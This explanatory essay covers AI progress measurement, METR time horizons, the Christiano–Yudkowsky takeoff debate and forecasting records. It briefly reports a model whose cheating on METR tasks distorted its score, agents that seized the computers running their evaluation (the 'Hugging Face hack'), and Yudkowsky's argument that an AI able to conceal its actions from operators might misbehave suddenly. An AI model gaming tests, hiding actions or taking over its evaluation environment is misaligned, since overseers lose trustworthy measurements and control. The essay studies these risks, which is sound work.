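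Such a score can also hide progress. For METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included a task in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's own research. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Counting only the useful designs would have shown no progress in that year.

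### The human range

People also judge machines by comparing them with people. Yudkowsky has long argued that the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein seems large only because we rarely compare either with a mouse or a chimpanzee. Bostrom makes a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). On a scale that included animals and possible machines, all humans would sit close together, so a steadily improving AI would soon pass from the level of the least intelligent person to that of the most intelligent.

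Scott Alexander illustrated how steady improvement can look like a jump with two invented scales. On both, AI reaches the level of a chimpanzee in 2035 and gains two points a year after that.

| Level | Points, first scale | Year reached | Points, second scale | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| "Village idiot" | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average person | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
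| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |

On the first scale, the AI takes 70 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. On the second, it takes five years, and by 2060 it is as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot.

Alexander thinks evolution supports something like the second scale. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, and about five million more to get to people. The difference between an average person and Einstein is ordinary variation within one species. But the time evolution took is a poor guide to how hard an ability is for engineers to build. Animals could recognise one another long before anyone did arithmetic, yet computers could multiply faster than any person decades before they could reliably recognise a cat.

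AI Impacts tested the claim by working out how long machines took to cross the human range at particular tasks, and found that the crossing can be quick but can also take decades. In chess, machines took roughly half a century to go from beginner level to better than any human. In Go, they took at least 30 years. In image recognition, they took only about three years to go from the accuracy of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

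A beginner at chess might have a rating of about 800 and a world champion a rating of about 2,800, so a program that gained 50 points a year would take 40 years to get from beginner to champion.

Go programs made most of their progress at levels that few outsiders paid attention to. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Comparable progress in chess took nine years, from the first time a program beat a grandmaster in a tournament, in 1988, to the year a program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

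Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about general intelligence, so decades of slow progress in two board games don't refute them. Language models are much more general than chess programs, and in mathematics they went from school level to research level in only a few years. Still, the chess record shows that the best humans can be far ahead of the weakest at a task, even though they all have the same kind of brain.

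### One record, several curves

Progress can look steady on one scale and sudden on another, and there may be no correct scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares AI tests with a thermometer. One more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, but one more point on an AI test can mean a trivial gain or an enormous one. For example, an AI that could make scientific breakthroughs at all would be transformative, and raising its success rate afterwards would matter much less. Lewis concludes that test scores can usually rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another.

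Ord uses chess as an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess players are usually rated by Elo, a logarithmic scale of playing strength on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of winning by ten. Chess programs' ratings have risen in roughly a straight line, so their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially.

Counting wins gives a third curve. Suppose a program starts 800 points below a champion whose strength never changes, and it gains 50 points a year. Ignoring draws, it wins about 1% of their games at first, 9% after eight years, 50% after 16, 91% after 24 and 99% after 32. This is an S-curve, and spectators would probably remember the middle 16 years as the time when computers got good at chess.

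Taking a logarithm can turn an exponential into a straight line, but it can't remove a singularity. If a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. A singularity can disappear, though, when one scale has a top and the other doesn't. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs between failures. Suppose that an AI gets 10% of its steps wrong and that this falls by one percentage point every year. After t years, it completes an average of

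100 / (10 − t)

steps for each mistake. This is 10 at the start, 20 after five years, 100 after nine and 1,000 about five weeks before the end of the tenth year, when it becomes infinite. The curve is a hyperbola, like the one that von Foerster fitted to world population. Yet all that has happened is that the AI's reliability has risen in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

Physicists once had a similar problem with black holes. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the edge, and physicists took decades to show that the infinity came only from their choice of coordinates.

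### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon as a way to express AI ability in human terms. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI attempt each task several times, fits a curve to show how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. That length is the time horizon, which is a little like the average time between failures. It describes how hard the tasks are for people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it is not how long an AI can work unattended, and AIs usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would.

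*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours in February 2026. The November update added much longer tasks. According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about a work week on these tasks, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year. However, the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, and Huxiu's figure for Astra was only 12 hours.

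These time horizons don't fit the simple picture of a task with many equally risky steps. If an AI made mistakes at a constant rate, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completed half the time. Huxiu's figures for Astra are 70 minutes at 80% and 12 hours at 50%, a tenfold difference. METR found that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This suggests that long tasks are hard partly because they are more likely to require something the AI can't do at all. If so, a model that acquires a missing skill could become able to do a whole group of tasks at once.

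Some apparent jumps come from the measurement. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was twice that of the leading model from two months earlier, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The real gain could have been slight or more than tenfold. The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of growth. When METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

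How METR (2026) counted cheating made an even larger difference to the result it reported in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted runs in which the model had cheated as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, according to R&D World. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

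At least one recent jump looks real. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra’s time horizon for tasks done without writing out its reasoning was probably between 15 and 40 minutes in 2026. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The test tasks were nearly too easy for Astra, so the estimate is rough, but even the low end of the wider uncertainty range, eight minutes, was well ahead of the forecast.

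Critics object that METR's tasks are unlike most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR itself acknowledges. A computer can score every task, the AI never has to deal with other agents, and few tasks can be ruined by a single mistake. Jobs that a single mistake can ruin are closer to the 100-step example, so one would expect AI to stay bad at them for longer and then improve more abruptly.

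Figures from inside the AI companies support the critics. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These tasks are much shorter than a work week, and the agents still failed most of them. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times as high, and he finds that the gap is widening. Staff may be giving agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is, but this probably can't explain so large a gap. OpenAI's two success rates were only 23% and 13% in March, though, so progress on real work has also been fast.

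An infinite time horizon would not prove that an AI was a superintelligence. An AI that succeeded 60% of the time on METR's kinds of task, however long they were, would have an infinite time horizon despite failing 40% of the time. Ord points out that even an AI that never failed at these tasks might be unable to keep learning, learn from a few examples or be creative, because the tasks don't test these abilities. Another AI might solve much harder problems with less computing power. An infinite time horizon also wouldn't necessarily shorten the generation time and so bring on a singularity, because it measures the length of tasks an AI can do, not how fast it does them.

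## Gradual or abrupt: the dispute over takeoff speed

People who agree about how fast AI is improving can still disagree about what the last years before superintelligence will be like. Some expect weaker AIs to have transformed the world by then, making it obvious that superintelligence was coming. Others think life could stay fairly normal until an AI passed some threshold, and then change completely. Paul Christiano is the best-known defender of the first view and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the second.

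### Christiano: weaker versions come first

In his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano wrote that the disagreement was mostly about what happens before anyone builds a superintelligence. He argued that a worse version of something is usually easier to build than a good one, and that a slightly worse version of a transformative AI would have nearly as large an effect. He therefore expected someone to build the worse version first, and the world to change visibly when they did. There would also be a financial incentive to build it. If a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much on an AI that merely transformed the world, and collected the profits in the meantime.

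He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. If growth starts at 4% and rises by half every year, to 6%, 9% and so on, it passes 100% in the ninth year. Output has already grown 2.6-fold over the fourth to seventh years, so this takeoff is slow. If growth instead triples every year, it passes 100% in the fourth year, after output has risen by only 58% in the first three. This takeoff is fast, although growth accelerates without a sudden break in both cases.

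Christiano thought the best objection to gradual takeoff was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Our brains are not so different from theirs, but chimpanzees have only a tiny fraction of our technological ability. He answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability. He argued that developers will be trying to make their AIs useful at every stage, so usefulness should improve more steadily. He accepted that nuclear weapons were a big exception to his rule.

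He also expected no sudden gain when people drop out of a process entirely, because by then they would be improving its output only modestly. This conflicts with the weak-links argument that the last tasks done by people hold back everything else.

In 2021 Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at about 30%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led work on the scenario *AI 2027*, put it at about 85%.

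### Yudkowsky: a threshold with little warning

Yudkowsky replied to the essay section by section in September 2021, and the two men then argued about it online. Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow by about 5% a year, with no boom before an AI killed everyone.

One of his reasons was that the economy is slow to accept improvements. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes much longer. Similarly, a company might have an AI that could drive a car perfectly, but the same technology might end the world a few years before regulators were due to approve the AI for driving.

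His other main reason was that a small improvement in a system can have a huge effect on what it does. In a nuclear reactor, each fission causes a certain average number of further fissions. If that number is 0.999, the reaction shrinks to about a 22,000th of its original size after 10,000 rounds. If it is 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thought that AI improving itself could behave this way, and he took human evolution as a sign that general intelligence could too. Fairly few genetic changes separate us from chimpanzees, and brains that evolved for tasks such as chipping stone axes could also design spacecraft.

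The comparison with a reactor is weaker than it looks. Software progress has a similar threshold, at r = 1. But in Eth and Davidson's example, software still improves enormously within a year when r is below 1, so people would notice an AI that was well below the threshold.

Yudkowsky's point about concealment doesn't depend on that comparison. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to behave, because its operators would catch it if it didn't, but one that could hide everything might misbehave at once. A small gain in ability would then completely change the AI's behaviour, after its earlier good behaviour had reassured people.

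He also doubted that the decisive invention would come from where everyone was already investing. The Wright brothers did not have the largest budget in transport, and the first atomic reactor was a tiny part of military research. Christiano replied that such surprises happen in neglected fields. He expected companies to be spending perhaps trillions of dollars on AI by the time it was close to transforming the world, which would leave few cheap breakthroughs to find.

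They had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted "crazy stuff at the end" but nothing unusual beforehand. They considered the income from Codex, OpenAI's new programming tool, but Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or if it took a massive leap in two. (They did later find a bet, on the mathematics olympiad.)

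### Slow, but sooner and not necessarily safer

A slow takeoff can mean more change sooner. If two people both expect superintelligence in 2035, the one who expects a slow takeoff thinks the economy will be booming by 2031, while the other thinks 2034 will look much like today. Yudkowsky found this framing disingenuous, because the two people need not agree on 2035. If they agreed instead that AI would start to transform the economy in 2031, the slow takeoff would reach superintelligence later. Both comparisons are fair, and which is more useful depends on which date you are surer of.

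Even a "slow" takeoff could leave little time. In 2021 Christiano expected people alone to double the efficiency of AI about once a year, and thought a doubling might take six months once AI did most of the work. Later doublings would be faster still. If each took half as long as the one before, all the doublings, starting with the six-month one, would fit into a single year.

Astral Codex Ten compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where the height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next but the slope is still dangerously steep to ski down.

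Christiano expects gradual progress and is still very frightened by it. In his lectures of November 2026, which 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in two if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. A gradual takeoff does offer warning, but that helps only if people act on it.

A gradual takeoff also requires people to use each weaker AI as it arrives. Christiano accepted that if people refused for years to let AI speed up AI research and then changed their minds, the takeoff would very likely be abrupt. Kokotajlo has a related worry that if takeoff comes late, enormous numbers of chips will have piled up by then, available for whatever method finally works.

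### How often technology jumps

Christiano's argument relies on most technologies improving without large jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) tested this on 38 historical trends. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. For example, if something had been improving by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years' progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

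Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years' progress, and 15 had one equal to a hundred or more. In many cases the earlier trend was too unclear to be sure that the jump broke with it. The researchers judged that 12 trends (32%) had a jump of over a century that clearly broke with the past, and that ten events caused all of these jumps. Nuclear weapons produced a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, produced a jump of about 2,000 years in the speed of messages across the ocean.

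The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is roughly an upper limit for similar technologies. Neither AI trend had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. Chess programs improved steadily from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 program that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, was not a large jump in image recognition either, though the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

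Of the 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the height of buildings or the size of ships, 11 had a jump of a century or more. None of the six trends in how well a product did its main job had a jump that large. This fits Christiano's answer about chimpanzees, since jumps seem to be rarer in the things that people are trying hardest to improve, but six trends is a small sample.

How large a jump looks can depend on the trend it is compared with. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Someone who expected the growth rate itself to rise would have been much less surprised.

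AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concluded that the chance of a large jump in any particular technology is quite low, and found the arguments that AGI would be different "uncompelling, but not decisively so". That seems about right as a starting point, but it applies only to sudden breaks, and a takeoff can fail Christiano's test without one.

Kokotajlo looked for earlier times when the world economy would have failed a version of that test with longer periods in the same four-to-one ratio. The best candidate was the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, when output seems to have doubled after not doubling in the previous 24,000 years. The records are very sparse, so this is weak evidence that growth across the whole economy took off abruptly once before.

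### Davidson's three years

In 2023 Tom Davidson tried to quantify a gradual takeoff in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He started from the amount of computing that would have been enough to train an AGI with 2020 methods. Companies get closer to this amount by spending more, buying better chips and finding methods that need less computing. As AI takes over tasks in research and the economy, it speeds up all three.

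For example, suppose an AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective computing as one able to do 20% of them. Closing the gap takes four years if effective computing grows tenfold a year, but only two if automation raises the growth to a hundredfold a year.

Davidson's median estimate for this stretch was three years. He gave a 10% chance that it would take less than three months, 25% less than a year, and 80% less than ten years. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

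The last step is so short partly because running an AI takes far less computing than training it. Under the model's default settings, training an AGI takes about ten trillion times as much computing as running it for a normal working year, according to the discussion of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Anyone with enough computing to train an AGI could therefore run an enormous workforce of AGIs.

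With the settings Davidson chose, his model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing and software have both improved faster than he assumed, and with newer figures the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). This large error in the date is little evidence about whether the takeoff itself will last three years.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

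In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. The group's newer model, published that December, measures takeoff from the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire programming staff. Eli Lifland, one of the model's designers, estimated a 30% chance of reaching superintelligence less than a year after that point, and a 60% chance of reaching it in less than three years.

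The speed depends mostly on research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In *AI 2027*, each doubling in the speed of research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, better taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, so the process would need more chips or other help to keep accelerating. Better taste was enough by itself in 38% of the simulations.

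By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had begun to account for the time it takes to retrain an AI with better methods, which is the generation time that Ord thought so important. Including it made very fast takeoffs less likely (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

They also forecast the automated coder in a new way, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers at a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. All three inputs are uncertain, especially the first, since a METR study had measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought these were too low.

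The group has also checked its scenario against events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The August update raised this to between 70 and 90%. This is a respectable result for a scenario that many people thought absurd, but the comparison covers only the part of the scenario before AI takes over the research.

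METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight adjustable inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In its median case, AI does over 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most simulations, research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. The model produces these results without assuming that AI will fully automate programming or develop superhuman research taste, so even its slower path leads to extremely powerful AI.

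Forecasts moved earlier again in November, after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as writing that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all". Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow a government. Most people in AI safety still thought such dangers were more likely to be a few years away. One sceptic complained that the METR report left out too much for anyone to judge it.

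Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of an AI that could fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many of the people changing their minds should have done so months earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's forecast for the automated coder had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between December and April, a shift large enough to show that such estimates are imprecise.

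### Byrnes: a new kind of AI

All these forecasts extrapolate from the progress of today's AI. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in his essay *Foom & Doom* (2025) that this could be a mistake. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain. He guessed that once such a system did anything impressive, turning it into a superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He contrasted this with the millions of person-years that the same step takes in *AI 2027*.

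Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. People invented writing, mathematics and science without anyone to copy, using brains that had hardly changed in 100,000 years. He concludes that there is a fairly simple way of learning that works for nearly everything. Language models gain a lot of their ability by imitating people, so they are useful long before they can work everything out for themselves. A system that didn't learn by imitation might seem to have little practical use until it was close to overtaking us.

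If he is right, the smooth curves for language models give no warning. Thirty person-years is also little work for an AI company. By the low estimate, OpenAI's chips could run two million artificial researchers, who would finish that work in minutes if experiments took no time.

Christiano's general answer applies here too. If a better way of learning is so useful, developers have good reason to adopt even an early, clumsy version of it, and that version should show up in their results. The last big change of method, the transformer design behind today's language models, offers some support for this. When Yudkowsky asked in 2021 whether the transformer had made the curves of AI progress jump, Christiano said that it hadn't really, and that it was a significant help but not a huge jump compared with making models larger.

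Yudkowsky suggested a way around this answer. The decisive technology might make little difference on the tasks that everyone measures, but improve much faster than its rivals on tasks that few people care about yet. Nobody would notice the jump until those tasks became important.

Another answer is that existing AI would have improved by the time the new kind arrived. Language models already do a growing share of AI research. The best of them might find Byrnes's method themselves, or they might be so capable by the time someone else found it that the new AI would be a much smaller advance. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the view that current designs may be unable to invent the ones that would replace them. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 make that view less plausible, but proving theorems is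 a different task from finding a new way to learn.

Byrnes's estimate of 30 person-years is a guess about a machine nobody has built. The brain is good evidence that such a way of learning exists, but much weaker evidence that the first working version would be only a few steps from superintelligence.

### What 2025 and 2026 have tested

Christiano has been right about much of the lead-up to superintelligence. In 2021 he predicted that AI would double the speed at which people and AI together improved AI before anything more dramatic happened. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could measure that, and METR's finding at Anthropic comes close to such a measurement.

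The money has also gone where Christiano expected. Today's leading AI comes from the major companies in an enormous industry, and so far no small team has overtaken them with a neglected idea. He was right that income from AI would grow fairly smoothly, but he badly underestimated how fast. He guessed that an AI programming tool might start at under $10 million a year and then double annually. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

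Yudkowsky has been right about the economy. AI has improved very quickly, but the US economy still grows by about 2% a year. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and nothing like that has happened yet. Sarma and colleagues point out that earlier technologies as important as AI took decades to change the economy, however quickly people started using them.

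By Christiano's test, a takeoff could count as fast even if AI itself improved smoothly all the way. If AI reached superintelligence in 2027 and world output doubled within a year soon afterwards, there would have been no time for a four-year doubling first. Kokotajlo noticed this problem in 2021, pointing out that AGI by 2030 would require the economy to be doubling already in 2029. Christiano's argument about weaker versions may well hold for AI's abilities but not for economic output, because a weaker AI that is replaced after a few months has little time to build anything.

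At least one small version of the danger has also already occurred. In what Christiano calls the Hugging Face hack, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. He thinks they followed nearly the same path as an attempted takeover would, but without aiming to take over completely or seeing humans as obstacles. The incident supports his belief that weaker versions come first, but it doesn't count against Yudkowsky, who always allowed that people could find precursors in hindsight.

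Neither man's view has had its main test yet, because people still direct AI research and no AI has built its own successor. Yudkowsky's threshold could lie anywhere beyond AI's current level, and Byrnes's new kind of AI would not show up in the figures until someone built it. Christiano predicted the smooth record so far, but it is also compatible with Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's views.

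## Why observers would be caught unprepared

Even the gradual takeoff that Christiano expects could surprise most people, because people are bad at judging growth.

### The pond puzzle

Suppose a lily doubles in size every day and covers a whole pond on day 30. It covers half the pond on day 29 and about 3% on day 25, so an owner who waited until the lily looked like a problem would have only a few days left to deal with it.

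In *The AI Bottle*, Toback applies a version of this puzzle to AI and warns that superintelligence could be a few doublings away while the pond still looks almost empty. But a pond's owner knows how big it is, whereas nobody knows how much further AI has to go. A pond that is 3% covered and one that is 0.003% covered both look empty from the bank, but the first will be full after five more doublings and the second after 15.

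In a 1975 study, the Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar and his co-author Sagaria showed people an index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to guess where it would stand five years later. The index grows exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 each year, so the answer is about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants guessed less than half of that.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summed up the results in a formula. If the true growth factor is e^b per year, people extrapolate as if it were αe^(βb). The term α reflects how willing someone is to name large numbers, and is usually about 1. The term β is the share of the growth rate people take into account, which was about 0.2 for tables of numbers and only 0.04 for graphs. In the example, b is 1, so someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 multiplies by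 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and arrives at about 400.

In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers found that people predicted exponential growth less accurately when they saw more data points. They showed 128 psychology students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers. Some saw 3, 20 and 148, for example, while others saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148. Predictions from three numbers were about three times as high as predictions from seven, and so closer to the truth. Wagenaar and Timmers think people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when more numbers are shown. If this carries over to AI, someone who tries every new model may notice less acceleration than someone who looks once a year.

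Hamann calls the increasingly cited 1975 study seriously flawed in *On getting it right by being wrong* (2022). But people have also misjudged growth in a real emergency. In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average answers rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%.

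Experts did badly too. In the middle of that month, 18 specialists in modelling infectious disease forecast the number of reported US cases. Their combined forecast gave an 80% chance of between 7,061 and 24,180 cases on March 22, less than a week away, and of between 10,500 and 81,500 on March 29. The actual figures were 33,404 and 139,061, according to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*. Part of the error may be due to expanded testing, which made reported cases rise faster than infections.

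### Better ways to show growth

People predict growth better when it is presented as a decline, for example as the falling amount of petrol a dollar buys instead of the rising price of petrol. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave students falling series instead of rising ones, the median student took account of more than half of the growth rate, and the best quarter gave roughly correct predictions.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, told 459 students at Swiss universities about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Students who read that cases would grow by 26% a day typically guessed that there would be 15,000 after 30 days, when the right answer was about a million. Students who read that cases would double every three days, which is the same rate, typically guessed 256,000. Others estimated how long it would take to reach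 a million cases, and their median answer was exactly right whether they were given the daily growth rate or the doubling time. Students who knew that people underestimate exponential growth still underestimated it themselves.

A logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth makes a straight line, also helps with predictions. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, showed students a graph of epidemics in three countries and asked which of two countries the third was likely to follow. On a logarithmic scale, 96% answered correctly, compared with 60% on an ordinary one. But only 42% could read a value off the logarithmic graph, compared with 86% for the ordinary one. Computer science students at first did no better than students of foreign languages. A short lesson reduced the errors with both graphs.

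People who follow AI closely already have help judging exponential growth, since METR reports doubling times and plots its time horizons on a logarithmic scale. Misjudged growth therefore better explains why the public and politicians would be surprised than why professional forecasters would be. But even someone who extrapolates exponentials perfectly will make forecasts that are far too low if growth is hyperbolic.

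### What forecasters expected of AI

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by the time it was written. Four of the 38 were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result on each test.

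| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so anyone who failed to expect it was likely to get all four questions wrong.

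Forecasters don't underestimate every technology, and in the same tournament they overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

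People have also often expected too much of AI. Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Hinton thought radiologists would soon be unnecessary. Sarma and colleagues mention an old tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The median date given by AI researchers moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047, in one from 2023. The later date was 24 years ahead, which is within that range, so the researchers may have been responding to real progress or repeating the old habit.

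Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. Forecasters' accuracy had almost no relation to their views about long-term dangers. The experts' better results on AI are therefore little reason to trust their forecasts of extinction.

### The olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six hard problems for some of the world's best school students. In early 2022, Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

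In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was enough for gold. Few mathematicians had expected AI to become so good so quickly, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* had called it entirely possible that the models would show no improvement.

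Yudkowsky won, though he too had thought the result unlikely. He had given it twice the probability that Christiano did, so in theory an observer who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If AI had failed, the observer should have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano proposed this scoring, but accepted that people could reasonably shift much less because neither man had thought very carefully about the question.

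He also wrote in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. His probability of AI that transforms the world by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. His estimates would change less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems, and the models failed only problem six in 2025, which is usually the hardest. But he didn't think the bet would show much about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. Few people had been working on automated proof, so there was hardly any trend to extend.

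### Mathematics in 2026

Olympiad problems have known answers, so a gold medal did not necessarily mean AI could do research, but it made mathematicians curious. According to Quanta Magazine, some who had dismissed the models as too unreliable tried them and were surprised to find that the models could help prove new results. *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, a doctoral student's essay from March 2026, told young mathematicians not to worry too much, but warned later readers that this advice might already be out of date.

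*AI in mathematics 2026* (2026) is by a mathematician in Madrid who volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI. The mathematician gave a talk in June and had to update it substantially within months. Seven weeks before the update, mathematicians were saying that AI could carry out research but not decide its direction. Since then, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had left academia for OpenAI on the day he received it. Klainerman reports that Jacob Tsimerman, another 2026 medallist, predicted that July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years.

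On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On October 6 the company released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts from many areas of mathematics.

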